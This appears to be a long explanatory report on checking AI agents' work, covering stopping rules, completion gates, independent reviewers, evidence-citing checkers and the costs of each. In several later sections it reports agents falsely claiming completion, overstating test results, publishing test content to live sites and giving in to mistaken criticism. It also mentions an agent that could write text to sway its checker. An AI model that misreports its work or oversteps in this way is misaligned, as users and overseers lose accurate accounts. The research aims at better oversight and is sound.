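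Repeated repairs can also make a result worse. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies loops in which both the checker and the repairer make mistakes. The repairer can then damage plans that were already correct, and the checker may accept more and more plans while fewer of them are actually valid. In a stress test on school mathematics problems, a stopping rule that averaged 0.72 rounds of repair left the share of valid answers 60.6 percentage points higher than always running five rounds did. The size of that gain reflects the harsh setting, but the risk of damaging correct work is a good reason to leave an item alone once solid evidence shows that it is met.

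Some actions can't be repeated safely. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, advises an agent that is unsure whether an earlier operation took effect to inspect the current state before trying again, especially if repeating the operation would have an additional effect, as sending a message would. If the catering subagent stopped before reporting whether it had written to the caterer, it should check the sent messages before writing again.

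### An audit prompt and two rules

The open-source coding agent oh-my-pi puts much of this procedure into a prompt. When the agent is pursuing a goal without the user, the harness inserts a hidden message that repeats the objective, lists the time and tokens used so far, and instructs the agent to continue. The message also prohibits redefining success around a smaller or easier part of the objective.

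Before the agent may mark the goal complete, it has to restate the objective as concrete deliverables and identify the source that would prove each one is done. Then it must read the files and run the commands again, because its memory of earlier work may be out of date. It may not mark the goal complete just because its token budget is nearly exhausted. If work remains, the agent leaves the goal active and stops, and the user or the software decides what happens next.

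The prompt is a completion gate because the agent that did the work also audits that work. (The experiments on final checking address how much such gates improve results.) The prompt also contains two rules that apply no matter who does the checking.

The check must be as broad as the claim. In the prompt's example, a file passing its own test doesn't prove that the whole feature works. In the workshop, a menu for the first day doesn't prove that the caterer can serve both days. For R7, the absence of booking calls in the hotel subagent's log covers only one agent and one way of booking. The claim covers every agent, and an agent could also have reserved rooms by email.

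An unknown item blocks completion just as a failed one does. The caterer's first quote didn't show whether R5 was met, so the orchestrator couldn't sign it off. Unknown items still need their own label because the orchestrator responds to them by looking for better evidence, whereas it changes the plan when an item is not met. If it had treated R5 as a failure, it might have replaced a good caterer.

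### Asking about the right stage of the work

A question can also be too broad for the work done so far. *SheetMind* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a spreadsheet system where one agent divides the user's instruction into subtasks, another performs one operation at a time, and a third reviews each operation.

In one version, the reviewer had to judge after every operation whether the spreadsheet now satisfied the subtask. Correct intermediate steps failed this test because later steps were still to come. Of the reviewer's 571 verdicts, 76 percent were rejections, and 95 percent of those followed an operation that had run successfully. The rejections led the working agent to repeat steps. It repeated its previous action 32 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent without a reviewer, and 39 percent of subtasks never finished, compared with 18 percent.

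The researchers then asked the reviewer only whether the latest operation had achieved its stated purpose. Negative verdicts fell to 4 percent and repeated actions to 2 percent. The new version also kept rejected steps in the agent's history and let any action through after two rejections, so these drops can't be attributed to the new question alone. Adding this reviewer to a single working agent raised the share of tasks solved by 4.5 percentage points.

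But even with the narrower question, 35 percent of tasks ended with a spreadsheet that looked finished but had the wrong content, so approving each step doesn't establish that the result is right. Also adding the agent that divides the instruction lowered that share to 24 percent, mainly because the system failed visibly more often, for example by leaving a subtask unfinished.

After the venue search for the workshop, the useful question is whether the venue holds 12 people and is free on both days. "Is there a complete plan for under €9,000?" can only be answered "no" at that point. After the merge, it is the right question to ask, and answers about individual steps can't replace it.

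### How products decide to stop

Several products now let a user set a goal and leave the agent to work until it meets the goal. They differ in who makes that decision and what the decider can inspect:

| Product | Who decides | What the decider can inspect | How the loop ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code `/goal` | A separate small model, after each turn | The condition and the conversation, with no tools | The model judges the goal met or impossible, or an error stops the run |
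| Codex goal mode | Codex itself | Whatever Codex can open or run | Codex judges the goal complete, or its token budget runs out |
| Outcomes in Claude Managed Agents | A separate grader in its own context | The result and a list of criteria, with tools | The grader is satisfied, or the agent reaches the limit on rounds |

In Claude Code, the evaluator's third possible verdict is "not yet met", and the reason it gives guides the next turn. Anthropic warns that the evaluator can judge only what Claude has shown in the conversation. It advises users to write a condition that Claude's output can demonstrate, and to state how Claude should prove it. For the workshop, "Print the three quoted prices and their sum, which must be below 9,000" is a better condition than "The plan is within budget" because it makes Claude show the calculation.

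The restriction matters more when subagents do the work. A subagent normally returns only its final message, so the searches behind the hotel price don't enter the conversation that the evaluator reads. If the subagent misread the price, the evaluator would see a total that adds up but includes the wrong price. The orchestrator can reduce this risk by opening the quotes itself before the evaluation. Claude Code skips the evaluation while a subagent is still running, so the evaluator won't judge the total before the last price arrives.

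In Codex, the agent that does the work also decides whether it is finished. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the goal text is both the starting prompt and the completion criterion. Software developer Simon Willison notes in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026) that the feature seems to work mainly through prompts that the program inserts at the end of a turn. Codex can open files and run tests while judging its work, which Claude Code's evaluator can't do. But it still has all its earlier assumptions when it judges, and OpenAI's *Follow a goal* says it stops when it is confident that it has met the condition. The guide therefore tells users to define "done" at the start and to name the commands or files that would prove progress.

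The third design combines a fresh view with access to the evidence. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a grader that scores each criterion separately and returns the gaps to the agent. This repeats for three rounds by default and at most 20. In a worked example in *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) asked an agent for a brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. The grader had seven topics to check and opened every cited page.

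The first draft covered five of the seven topics. It lacked a figure for one type of electricity charge and cited a news article for a company's losses. The second draft covered six. It cited a press release for the losses, which the company had filed with the US securities regulator, but the grader rejected the press release because the list required an annual or quarterly report. The third draft passed on all seven topics about 13 minutes after the start.

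Nowicki and Bhat warn that, by default, graders fail by approving everything. A grader can approve text against a criterion such as "covers electricity charges" after a superficial check, whereas "states a price per kilowatt" requires it to find a number. The demand for an annual or quarterly report was stricter than anything in the task. A user can add such a condition, but an orchestrator that added it without asking would be inventing a requirement. The example is a single run that the vendor chose to publish, so it illustrates the loop but doesn't measure how well it works.

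*KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes a coding assistant in which one model makes a change and a second model rereads it, runs the tests and compares it with the original request. The second model receives the whole conversation, including the first model's explanations of why its work is correct.

### Sauron's receipts

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents Sauron, a checker that attaches a receipt to every verdict. The receipt lists the facts behind the verdict and their sources, so a person can retrace the decision without repeating the whole check.

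Sauron starts with a list of criteria, the agent's final response, the final state of its files and data, and the log of its actions. A small model groups criteria that are likely to need the same evidence. For each group, an investigator searches the state and the log with queries that return limited amounts of text. When it finds something relevant, it submits a claim with the exact location of the source.

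A separate step retrieves that source and checks the claim. Software compares exact values, and another model call checks claims that need interpretation, using only the claim and the cited passage. The investigator then proposes a verdict for each criterion, and Sauron accepts it only if verified claims support it. If the investigator runs out of budget, the remaining criteria count as unmet and are marked as lacking evidence.

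In the researchers' example, a user asks an assistant to track February's spending and update a savings report. The assistant replies that it has done so. One criterion requires the Amazon total in the report to match the account data. Sauron finds $1,147 in the report but $1,832.48 in the data the assistant had retrieved, so it marks the criterion unmet and cites both figures in the receipt. A receipt for the workshop's R4 would cite the three quotes, the sum, and the limit in the user's own words.

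Sauron also requires evidence to cover the full set when a criterion contains a word such as "all", "every" or "none". In groups of eight or more criteria, another model call decides whether the verified claims cover all of that set, only part of it, or an unclear share. Similarly, a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that something is absent from text the search didn't reach.

The main test used 100 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 acted as a personal assistant. People had judged 2,586 criteria, about 30 percent of which were unmet. Sanayei and colleagues measured how well each checker found the unmet ones:

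F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of "unmet" verdicts that were correct, and R is the share of truly unmet criteria that the checker found. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, Sauron scored 0.96 and cost about $3 per run, or 12 cents per criterion. Gandalf, the strongest of four existing checkers, scored 0.92 and cost more. A checker that read only the agent's final response scored 0.65.

A further test was harder on the other checkers. The researchers planted 637 faults in recorded runs and paired each faulty version with a clean one:

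| Checker | Faults detected | False alarms on clean versions |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric, with the full log | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf, with the full log | 74% | 7% |
| Gandalf, without the log | 52% | 43% |

Gandalf did considerably better with access to the log, but still not as well as Sauron. The difference was largest when the log and the final state disagreed, for instance when an agent tried to save something and the save had no effect. Sauron, which compares the two, caught every fault of that kind without a false alarm. In the workshop example, such a fault would occur if the log showed the orchestrator replacing the hotel but the delivered page still named the old one.

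Removing the log from Sauron lowered F1 by 0.15, more than removing any other part tested. Removing the separate check on claims lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40 percent. For a low-stakes request, inspecting the right sources may therefore be worth paying for even when verifying every claim is not.

These results come from one agent and one kind of work, and the planted faults did not include failures in how an agent and its subagents interact. The criteria were also fixed in advance under human supervision, so the test can't show what happens when a list omits something. Verified evidence can still lead to a false verdict, for example if the agent wrote text to sway the checker.

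Sauron's verdicts differed from the human verdicts on 65 of the 2,586 criteria. In 48 of those cases, Sauron interpreted the criterion more strictly than the people did, often because of the criterion's literal wording or a single clause in it. Only three of the differences were about what the evidence showed. The other 62 were about what the criterion meant, and a clearer requirement list could have prevented some of them.

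## How much final checking helps, and who should do it

The workshop's orchestrator signed off each item of its own plan, but it could have used a separate model to do the checking. Two experiments from 2026 are relevant to that choice, and they at first appear to disagree. In one, a final self-check seemed to matter more than any other stage of the system. In the other, the researchers advise against asking an agent to recheck its own work at the end and recommend a separate reviewer.

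### A self-check in travel planning

*PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) added four stages to an ordinary agent, each built around a short prompt. In PLAN, the agent writes a plan before it uses any tool. In INSPECT, it compares the results with the plan after every three rounds of tool calls. In EVOLVE, which follows a failed tool call, it must work out the cause and try a different approach. VERIFY runs once, just before the final answer.

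The VERIFY prompt tells the agent to reread the question, list every requirement in it and mark each one as satisfied or not. The agent then fixes the failed items if it has enough information, notes what is missing if it doesn't, and checks the format. The prompt also tells the agent not to discard its work, because without that instruction agents sometimes threw away a good answer and started again.

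The researchers tested the system on 120 travel-planning tasks with five models. The requests resemble the workshop's. In one, four people wanted a return flight that arrived between 11:00 and 15:00. The plain agent chose a flight that landed at 10:10, used the same restaurant on two days and listed a sight without leaving time to visit it. The self-check found all three faults, and the plan's score rose from 0.25 to 0.94.

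To find out what each stage contributed, Zhang, Popa and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are averages over the five models:

| Set-up | Score | Compared with all four stages | Compared with the plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 53.1 | −10.7 | |
| All four stages | 63.8 | | +10.7 |
| Without PLAN | 52.4 | −11.4 | −0.7 |
| Without INSPECT | 59.6 | −4.2 | +6.5 |
| Without EVOLVE | 53.0 | −10.8 | −0.1 |
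| Without VERIFY | 50.5 | −13.3 | −2.6 |

The paper concludes that VERIFY matters most because removing it lowered performance the most, by 13.3 points. But the whole system scores only 10.7 points higher than the plain agent, so 13.3 points can't be the gain from adding a final check to a plain agent.

The last column explains the mismatch. With the other three stages but no VERIFY, the agent scored 2.6 points lower than with no stages at all. Four of the five models showed a drop. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.0 as a plain agent and 76.4 with PLAN, INSPECT and EVOLVE but no final check. Some of VERIFY's apparent value therefore comes from offsetting harm that the other prompts do when no check follows them. The losses from removing each of the four stages also add up to almost 40 points, nearly four times the total gain, which can happen only if the stages depend heavily on each other.

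The comparison doesn't include a plain agent with only VERIFY added, so it doesn't directly measure the gain from that check alone, which could be larger or smaller than 10.7 points.

### Mistakes made while writing the final plan

There is still good reason to expect a check at this point to help somewhat. Zhang, Popa and colleagues ran a rule-based program over 112 failed travel plans, looking for conflicts with the user's request and with what the agent's tools had returned. It found a conflict in 27. In all 27, the agent had retrieved the right value earlier, and the wrong one first appeared when it assembled the final plan.

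With their standard settings, the models did all their extended thinking in the first turn, and 99.2 percent of the steps that produced a final plan contained none. Tripling the thinking allowance brought no consistent improvement, because the models used only about 230 tokens of it, all at the start. VERIFY makes the agent reason after it has collected more than 20 tool results and has to fit them together.

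Merging subagents' outputs is a similar step. Suppose the hotel's offer is for €4,600 but the orchestrator copies it onto the page as €4,200. The page then shows a total of €8,900, and the plan appears to meet R4. The orchestrator already has the right price, so it only needs to compare the page with the offer.

This kind of mistake accounts for only a quarter of the failed plans, however, and some errors become hard to undo long before they are visible. The researchers took failed runs and had a model continue from successively later points to see when it could no longer reach a good plan. In the 20 cases where they could locate that point, it came at the first step in four, in the middle of the run in 14 and at the last step in two. For example, if the workshop venue had no hotel within 15 minutes' walk, a final check would show that R6 was unmet, but the repair would have to start with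 the venue. The continuing model received no feedback, so a model that knew what was wrong might have recovered from a later point. The method is also imprecise, because a single attempt came within one step of the majority verdict only 63 percent of the time.

### Finding the unmet requirement

In the results above, the agent judged for itself which requirements it had missed. Zhang, Popa and colleagues also ran a version in which the benchmark's own grading program supplied that information. It reported which constraints were unmet, such as a hotel price outside the requested range, but never how to meet them. With Claude Opus 4.6, the two versions compare as follows:

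| Tasks | Plain agent | PIVOT, judging itself | PIVOT, told what is unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86.0% | 89.3% | 96.2% |
| Shopping | 50.8% | 55.8% | 98.3% |
| General questions needing web search | 57.0% | 64.8% | 71.5% |

On the shopping tasks, the agent could fix nearly every order once it knew what was wrong, but it completed little more than half on its own. Feedback raised the score of the much weaker Qwen3-235B from 20.0 to 76.7 percent. Since the same program supplied the feedback and awarded the score, these figures are an upper limit that no ordinary system could reach. They still show that the agent's main weakness on such tasks was noticing unmet requirements, which were comparatively easy to fix.

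The web-search questions are different because agents often failed to find the necessary information. Knowing that an answer is incomplete doesn't help much if the same searches keep returning the same pages.

Reviewers have the same difficulty as agents that check themselves. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, deleted one branch of code from each of 15 correct software patches. GPT-4.1 caught 53 percent of these omissions and the small model Llama-3.1-8B caught 7 percent. When the researchers named the missing piece, both models caught all 15. A requirement list gives a reviewer some of the same help by naming what should be there, but somebody still has to compare each item with the result.

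### Seventeen ways to check coding work

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared checks at four points in a run. They tested two ways of instructing the agent at the start to verify its work, three kinds of reminder during the work, eight completion gates and four forms of independent review. Seven coding models attempted about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, three times per task. Terminal-Bench contains jobs that an agent does by typing commands, and SWE-bench Verified contains real problems in open-source software.

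Without any of these additions, the models solved 55.1 percent of the Terminal-Bench tasks on average and 70.9 percent of the SWE-bench ones. The table gives the change in percentage points, and the cost as a multiple of the ordinary run:

| Type of check | Terminal-Bench | Cost | SWE-bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
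| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Completion gates | +0.7 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76 for those that reject the work | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56 for those that reject the work |
| Independent review | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

The costs of independent review, which include the agent's revisions, are low partly because Qwen3.7-Plus did all the reviewing. It costs less per token than six of the seven models whose work it checked.

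On SWE-bench, the best gate raised the average score by 6.2 points and the best reviewer by 6.6, so the strongest reason to choose the reviewer there is its lower price. On Terminal-Bench, the reviewer was both better and cheaper. Small differences between designs mean little, because with about 90 runs per model, one more solved run raises that model's score by 1.1 points. The effect also varied widely between models. Review raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's SWE-bench score by 13.8 to 20.7 points, while one of the four review designs lowered GLM-5.2's by 3.4. The researchers chose tasks partly by how well agents did on them without extra checks, to leave room for improvement, so the gains could be smaller on a normal mix of work.

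Another test used 18 visual tasks, such as games and interactive 3D scenes. People compared each result with one from an ordinary run without knowing which was which. The initial instructions and the reminders did slightly worse than the ordinary run, by a net 3.2 percentage points of preferences, and the gate did slightly better, by 2.7 points. Independent review beat the ordinary run by 13.2 to 23.8 points. Much of that advantage came from one model, Qwen3.8-Max, with net preferences of 71 to 92 points. Averaged over the other six models, the advantage was about 4 to 13 points.

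### Why another self-check adds little in coding

Coding agents already check their work before they stop. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on Terminal-Bench tasks. The researchers found the first point in each run where the agent had a complete solution, rebuilt that state and tested it with the official grader. After that point, the agents checked their solution in 99.5 percent of runs.

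The agents detected 61 percent of the wrong solutions and repaired 49 percent of those they detected. When an agent's check found nothing wrong, the solution was correct only about half the time. These checks and repairs were still useful, since accuracy rose by an average of 25 points between the first complete solution and the final one. But a "check your work" gate mostly repeats what the agent has just done, and the agent is likely to overlook the same faults again. Repair is also a serious obstacle in coding, unlike in the shopping tasks.

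An agent may also check the work against a standard it invented. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compares combinations of models and harnesses, 35 of 45 failed runs ended with a final report, and in all 35 reports the agent said it had verified each specified requirement.

In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, the wording of the gates affected how much they helped. A request to reread the changes and look for mistakes gained 0.7 and 0.5 points on the two benchmarks. The most successful gate gained 6.0 and 6.2 points by telling the agent, before time ran out, that an automated check had found the task incomplete. No check had been run, and the harness sent the message whether or not the work was correct. Agents responded by working much longer. In a version that sent the message only once the agent stopped, they typically took 12 to 19 more steps, compared with 4 to 6 after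 the request to reread.

That extra work can spoil a good result. In one run, a gate prompted Kimi-K2.7-Code to test a website deployment the way a user would. The agent published test content to the live pages, left it there and failed a task it had passed in an ordinary run. An orchestrator would break R7 in the same way if it checked a hotel's availability by reserving rooms.

None of the eight gates included an instruction for the agent to list the task's requirements, so their poor results are not evidence against a check that works through such a list, like the one in PIVOT's VERIFY prompt.

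### What the independent reviewer did

The reviewer started in a fresh context with the original task and access to the agent's working environment. Its instructions came close to an item-by-item sign-off:

1. List every requirement of the task and give each a weight, from 3 for a core requirement to 1 for something merely desirable. Identify where a solution could look right and still be wrong, and add an item for that with a weight of 3.
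2. Test each item by running the finished work the way a user would. Calculate the expected answer independently, and repeat any test that fails to run.
3. Mark an item as met only if a test demonstrated it. Before doing so, consider whether a wrong answer could have passed the same test, and whether the reviewer has repeated the agent's own mistake.

The reviewer wasn't allowed to change the work. It returned its list with evidence for each item. The agent then received the unmet requirements and had one chance to meet them. After that, the harness accepted the result without another review.

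In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to write a search pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an IP address. MiniMax-M2.5 ran 39 tests of its own and passed them all but failed the task, because its pattern worked only when the date came after the address. In another run of the same task, a reviewer tried a line with the date first, and the agent corrected the pattern and passed. In a third run, a gate rejected the work, which led the same model to find the mistake without a fresh reviewer.

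A reviewer can also raise a correct objection too late. In a different task, the reviewer showed that GLM-5.2's program failed to clean up after a cancellation, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent fixed the problem.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared reviewers who saw only the agent's changes with reviewers who also saw its reasoning and actions. The extra information gave no consistent advantage and raised the cost of the reviewing itself by 29 to 43 percent, so the researchers recommend giving the reviewer the task and the changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends starting from the acceptance criteria and the finished work. It also warns that giving a model a separate role doesn't make it independent, because it may share the first model's training biases or rely on the same misleading documents.

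For merged work, the reviewer needs to see the whole result. In an example from *StructAgent* (2026), an agent had to fill in the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet, but declared the task finished after entering eight. A separate completion check covered all the required cells, rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 were filled. The orchestrator should likewise give a reviewer of the workshop plan the user's messages, the requirement list, the final page, the three quotes and the action logs.

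### More rounds or more reviewers

The researchers also tried repeating the review, and using several reviewers who couldn't see each other's findings. This is what happened on Terminal-Bench:

| Review | Tasks solved | Total cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| One reviewer, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One reviewer, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
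| Two reviewers, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four reviewers, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

Most of the benefit of repeated review came from the second round. Going from one reviewer to four cost 15 cents more per run and solved another 3.1 percent of tasks, or about $5 per additional task solved. Going from one round to four cost about $9 per additional task. Four reviewers are cheaper because the agent receives all their objections together and revises once, whereas with repeated rounds it starts working again after each one.

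The averages again hide some losses. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5 to 70.2 percent but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7 to 58.3 percent.

### What could reconcile the two experiments

The two main results measure different things. PIVOT's 13.3 points are the loss from removing a check from a system built around it, while the coding figures are gains from adding a check to an agent that already tests its work. The tasks also differ. An agent working on a travel task often has all the facts in its conversation and can find a mistake by rereading them, but a bug may appear only when someone runs the program with an input the agent hadn't considered.

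The independent reviewer also had several advantages: it had a fresh context, was a different model from the one that did the work, wrote a list of requirements and ran its own tests. Other studies only partly separate the effects of these advantages.

The evidence for checking in a fresh context is mixed. *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, found that Claude Code claimed success in 82 percent of its failed attempts and Codex in 71 percent. A fresh judge that saw only the final camera images recognised 70 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 81 percent of Codex's. The agents had already received those images but hadn't used them properly. These percentages cover only false claims, so they don't measure how often the judge would have rejected a successful attempt.

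*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a much smaller effect. In a test with 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, reviewing in a fresh session scored 28.6 percent on F1, the measure used in the tests of Sauron, compared with 27.1 percent for reviewing in the original conversation. The difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is also imperfect because only the reviewer in the original conversation had seen the original request.

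Having a different model do the second review may help more than running another session with the original model. One review by the original model and one by another model together found 56.7 percent of the planted errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7 percent. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model being a better reviewer. A lightweight outside model had no advantage over the original one.

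Clear instructions on what to check seem to matter even when the model stays the same. In Zhang, Han and colleagues' *VeriHarness* (2026), a model makes ten attempts at an office task, such as a report or spreadsheet, and then checks them against the source files. In one investigation, it settles the points on which the attempts differ. In another, it questions what they have in common and looks for requirements that all ten may have missed. It then picks the best attempt and revises it. This process raised average scores by 6.2 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 with Claude Opus 4.8. Running both investigations in one context lowered scores by only 0.8 points. When the task was just to pick an attempt, a checker with the same files and tools but without these instructions achieved about half the gain. The method takes a lot of computation, though, because it needs ten complete attempts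 before checking begins.

The case for having the reviewer run tests is stronger, provided they test the right thing. In Guo and colleagues' main comparison, GPT-4.1 caught 69 percent of defective patches when given well-organised but unchecked evidence, but it also rejected 62 percent of the good ones. After the researchers added the results of the official tests, it judged all 122 patches correctly, and five of the six reviewers improved on both measures. But a real reviewer doesn't have the official tests. When the system had to generate its own, it still rejected 66 percent of the good patches, and a patch that passed its generated test was correct only 30 percent of the time.

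Neither PIVOT nor *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* includes a comparison that removes only the requirement list, so the effect of the list alone is unknown. Both tested single agents that assembled many pieces of information, rather than results merged from several subagents. Applying their findings to the workshop is therefore an inference, and the size of the gain there is unknown.

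### When the reviewer is wrong

A false objection costs money and can damage good work. *PIVOT* found that the built-in critic in a rival system, SE-Agent, raised more false alarms as the model it advised improved. With Claude Opus 4.6, only about half of its objections were right. It made 95 unnecessary corrections, and 40 of them lowered the score. For example, a complaint about an expensive flight could lead the agent to rewrite the whole trip and lose some of the sights.

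Coding agents give in to mistaken criticism too. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), agents made unnecessary edits after 56 to 80 percent of mistaken complaints, depending on the model, and sometimes broke working code. Rules telling agents to stand firm didn't solve the problem, because one model then left the code unchanged after 54 to 70 percent of valid bug reports. Having the agent record its claims about the work before replying to the complaint worked better. Agents then made unnecessary edits after 23 to 50 percent of mistaken complaints, and the same model attempted a fix for all 11 valid reports. The workshop's orchestrator has such a record if it kept the evidence for each item. If a reviewer objects that the catering is too expensive, the orchestrator can reopen the quotes, see that the total is €8,900 and keep the caterer.

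A reviewer that is allowed to run tests may not use them well. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) asked a coding agent to judge 300 short programs. The agent accepted none of the faulty programs but rejected 18.2 percent of the correct ones. In 168 of the 171 cases where it ran commands, it first replaced the program with its own version and tested only that. Stronger models made fewer false objections. Under the same prompt, Claude Opus rejected 3.8 percent of correct programs, while the smaller Claude Haiku rejected 18.6 percent.

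An objection should name the requirement, quote the user's words and show the evidence. The orchestrator should confirm the objection before changing anything, especially if the item already has a well-supported sign-off.

### Choosing a reviewer by stakes and cost

Whether a review is worthwhile depends on how likely the work is to be wrong, how good the reviewer is and how much a mistake would cost. It pays for itself if

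p · d · r · L > c + (1 − p) · f · h · L

Here p is the chance that the result misses a requirement, d the chance that the reviewer notices, and r the chance that the agent then fixes it. When the result is good, f is the chance that the reviewer objects anyway, and h the chance that the agent spoils the result in response. L is the loss from delivering a bad result, and c is the price of the review.

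Suppose that d is 60 percent, r is 50 percent, f is 20 percent and h is 40 percent. These values are close to some of those measured above, but they come from different tasks and don't describe any one system. Even ignoring the resources it uses, the review then does more good than harm only if at least 21 percent of the results would otherwise be wrong. If the reviewer objects to only 4 percent of good results, the threshold drops to about 5 percent. For work that is usually right, avoiding false objections matters at least as much as catching more errors.

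Ordinary software should do the checks it can do reliably, whatever the stakes. Adding three prices or counting pages takes almost no computation and produces few false objections.

For the remaining requirements, a self-check against the list is enough if a mistake, such as a clumsy sentence in a draft, would do little harm and be easy to undo.

If the user will act on the result, one separate reviewer is a sensible default. In the coding experiments, this added at most 25 percent to the cost. The reviewer should be a capable model with a fresh context and access to the evidence.

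Several reviewers are worth using when a mistake would cost far more than the few extra dollars it takes to avoid each problem. At least one should be a different model. They should report together so that the agent revises only once. If the next action can't be undone, the user should approve it as well.

By this rule, the workshop plan needs one reviewer while it is a proposal. Before anyone commits nearly €9,000 to non-refundable bookings, a second reviewer and the user's approval are worth the small extra effort.

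## How a fully ticked list can still be wrong

A developer asked a coding agent to recheck task 211 item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that it had gone through the documentation, the code and some executable checks, that all 10 items were in place, and that the feature was functionally complete. In the next message, the developer reported that adding an extra IP address had failed because the SQLite database had no `extra_ips` column.

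Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, give this as an example of inaccurate self-reporting. The conversation doesn't show why the agent missed the column. One sign of trouble was that the agent mentioned ten finished parts and "executable verification", but no attempt to add an IP address. Making the user's own action an item on the list guards against this. In this case, the item would be "add an extra IP address, save it and read it back".

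The case comes from 20,574 real coding sessions, in which the researchers found 16,118 episodes where a developer visibly corrected or objected to an agent's work. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.6 percent of those episodes. This is a percentage of episodes, not sessions, and it excludes errors that developers fixed silently or never noticed. From February 2025 to April 2026, episodes of all kinds became rarer per user message, but inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of them. That growth was not statistically significant when code editors and command-line tools were considered separately.

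### Three ways to overstate success

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined what agents get wrong in such reports. They started from 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' annotations and kept a case only if a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or corrected it. They could classify 339 of the resulting claims, and in 235 of those (69.3 percent) the agent had overstated the success of the work.

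The 69.3 percent can't be taken as the rate for all agent work, because every claim in the collection was a problem that a user had caught and an agent had conceded. The researchers also drew a random sample of 435 work reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2 percent). That sample covers only public projects whose developers had opted into logging, and the count includes minor errors, such as a wrong number of files, as well as false claims of completion.

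The 235 claims fall into three groups, with two claims belonging to more than one. The largest group, with 110 claims, involves unfinished requirements. In one case, an agent had to update a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a project). It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the work to the main project, while the pull request took its changes from the contributor's own copy. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts.

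In 71 claims, the promised behaviour was missing under some condition. One task required a database to have the same indexes, which speed up searches, on newly created, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But the code stopped early whenever a table already had a key made of several columns, so such a table would never have received its missing indexes.

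In the remaining group of 56 claims, agents took an intermediate result as proof of the final one. For example, an agent rebuilt a plugin that had been freezing at startup, and the plugin passed a test in 19 milliseconds, but the test used a stand-in for the real program. The agent assured the user that the plugin should now start normally, but it froze again on the user's next attempt.

These errors are hard to notice because in all three cases the agent had done real work and the tests had passed. The table lists a sign, a countermeasure and an example from the workshop for each.

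| Error | Sign | Countermeasure | In the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished requirement | The evidence lists actions, such as tests and uploads, but not the present state of what the user asked for | Open the thing named in the requirement and check every part of it | The hotel's offer covers rooms for only ten people, but the orchestrator ticks R2 |
| Behaviour missing under a condition | The requirement covers several situations and the evidence covers only some | List the situations and attach evidence for each | The €4,200 hotel price applies only to rooms booked today, which R7 forbids |
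| Intermediate result as proof | The check and the claim are about different things, often joined by "should" or "ensures" | Try the result the way the user will, or mark the requirement unknown | A map showing the hotel and the venue in the same district serves as proof of R6 |

Another 28 of the 339 claims were backed by real evidence about the wrong thing. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had passed on an older version of the software. The sign of this error is evidence without a version or a date, and the remedy is to record both beside the tick.

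Agents also misreported the results of their checks. One agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line ending in "No fixes applied" and reported "All clean." The line showed only that the checker had run, and a later check found an error. Keeping the full output would have prevented the mistake.

Correcting a false report took a median of three further user messages and about six minutes of recorded agent time, though some cases took far longer. Software can catch many false claims before a user has to. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the agents' reports and activity logs. With a simple request to find unfaithful claims, the model found 60 percent of those the researchers had identified. A detector built around their categories, using the same model, found 87 percent and raised fewer false alarms. The two set-ups differed in other ways too, so the categories may not explain all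 of the improvement.

### Tests that repeat the agent's own mistake

The value of a passing test as evidence depends on where the test came from, even though it seems more reliable than an agent's word. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, taken from the histories of real software projects. Each request began in a new conversation, on whatever code the agent had left behind. Hidden tests graded every submission, and the agents never learned the results.

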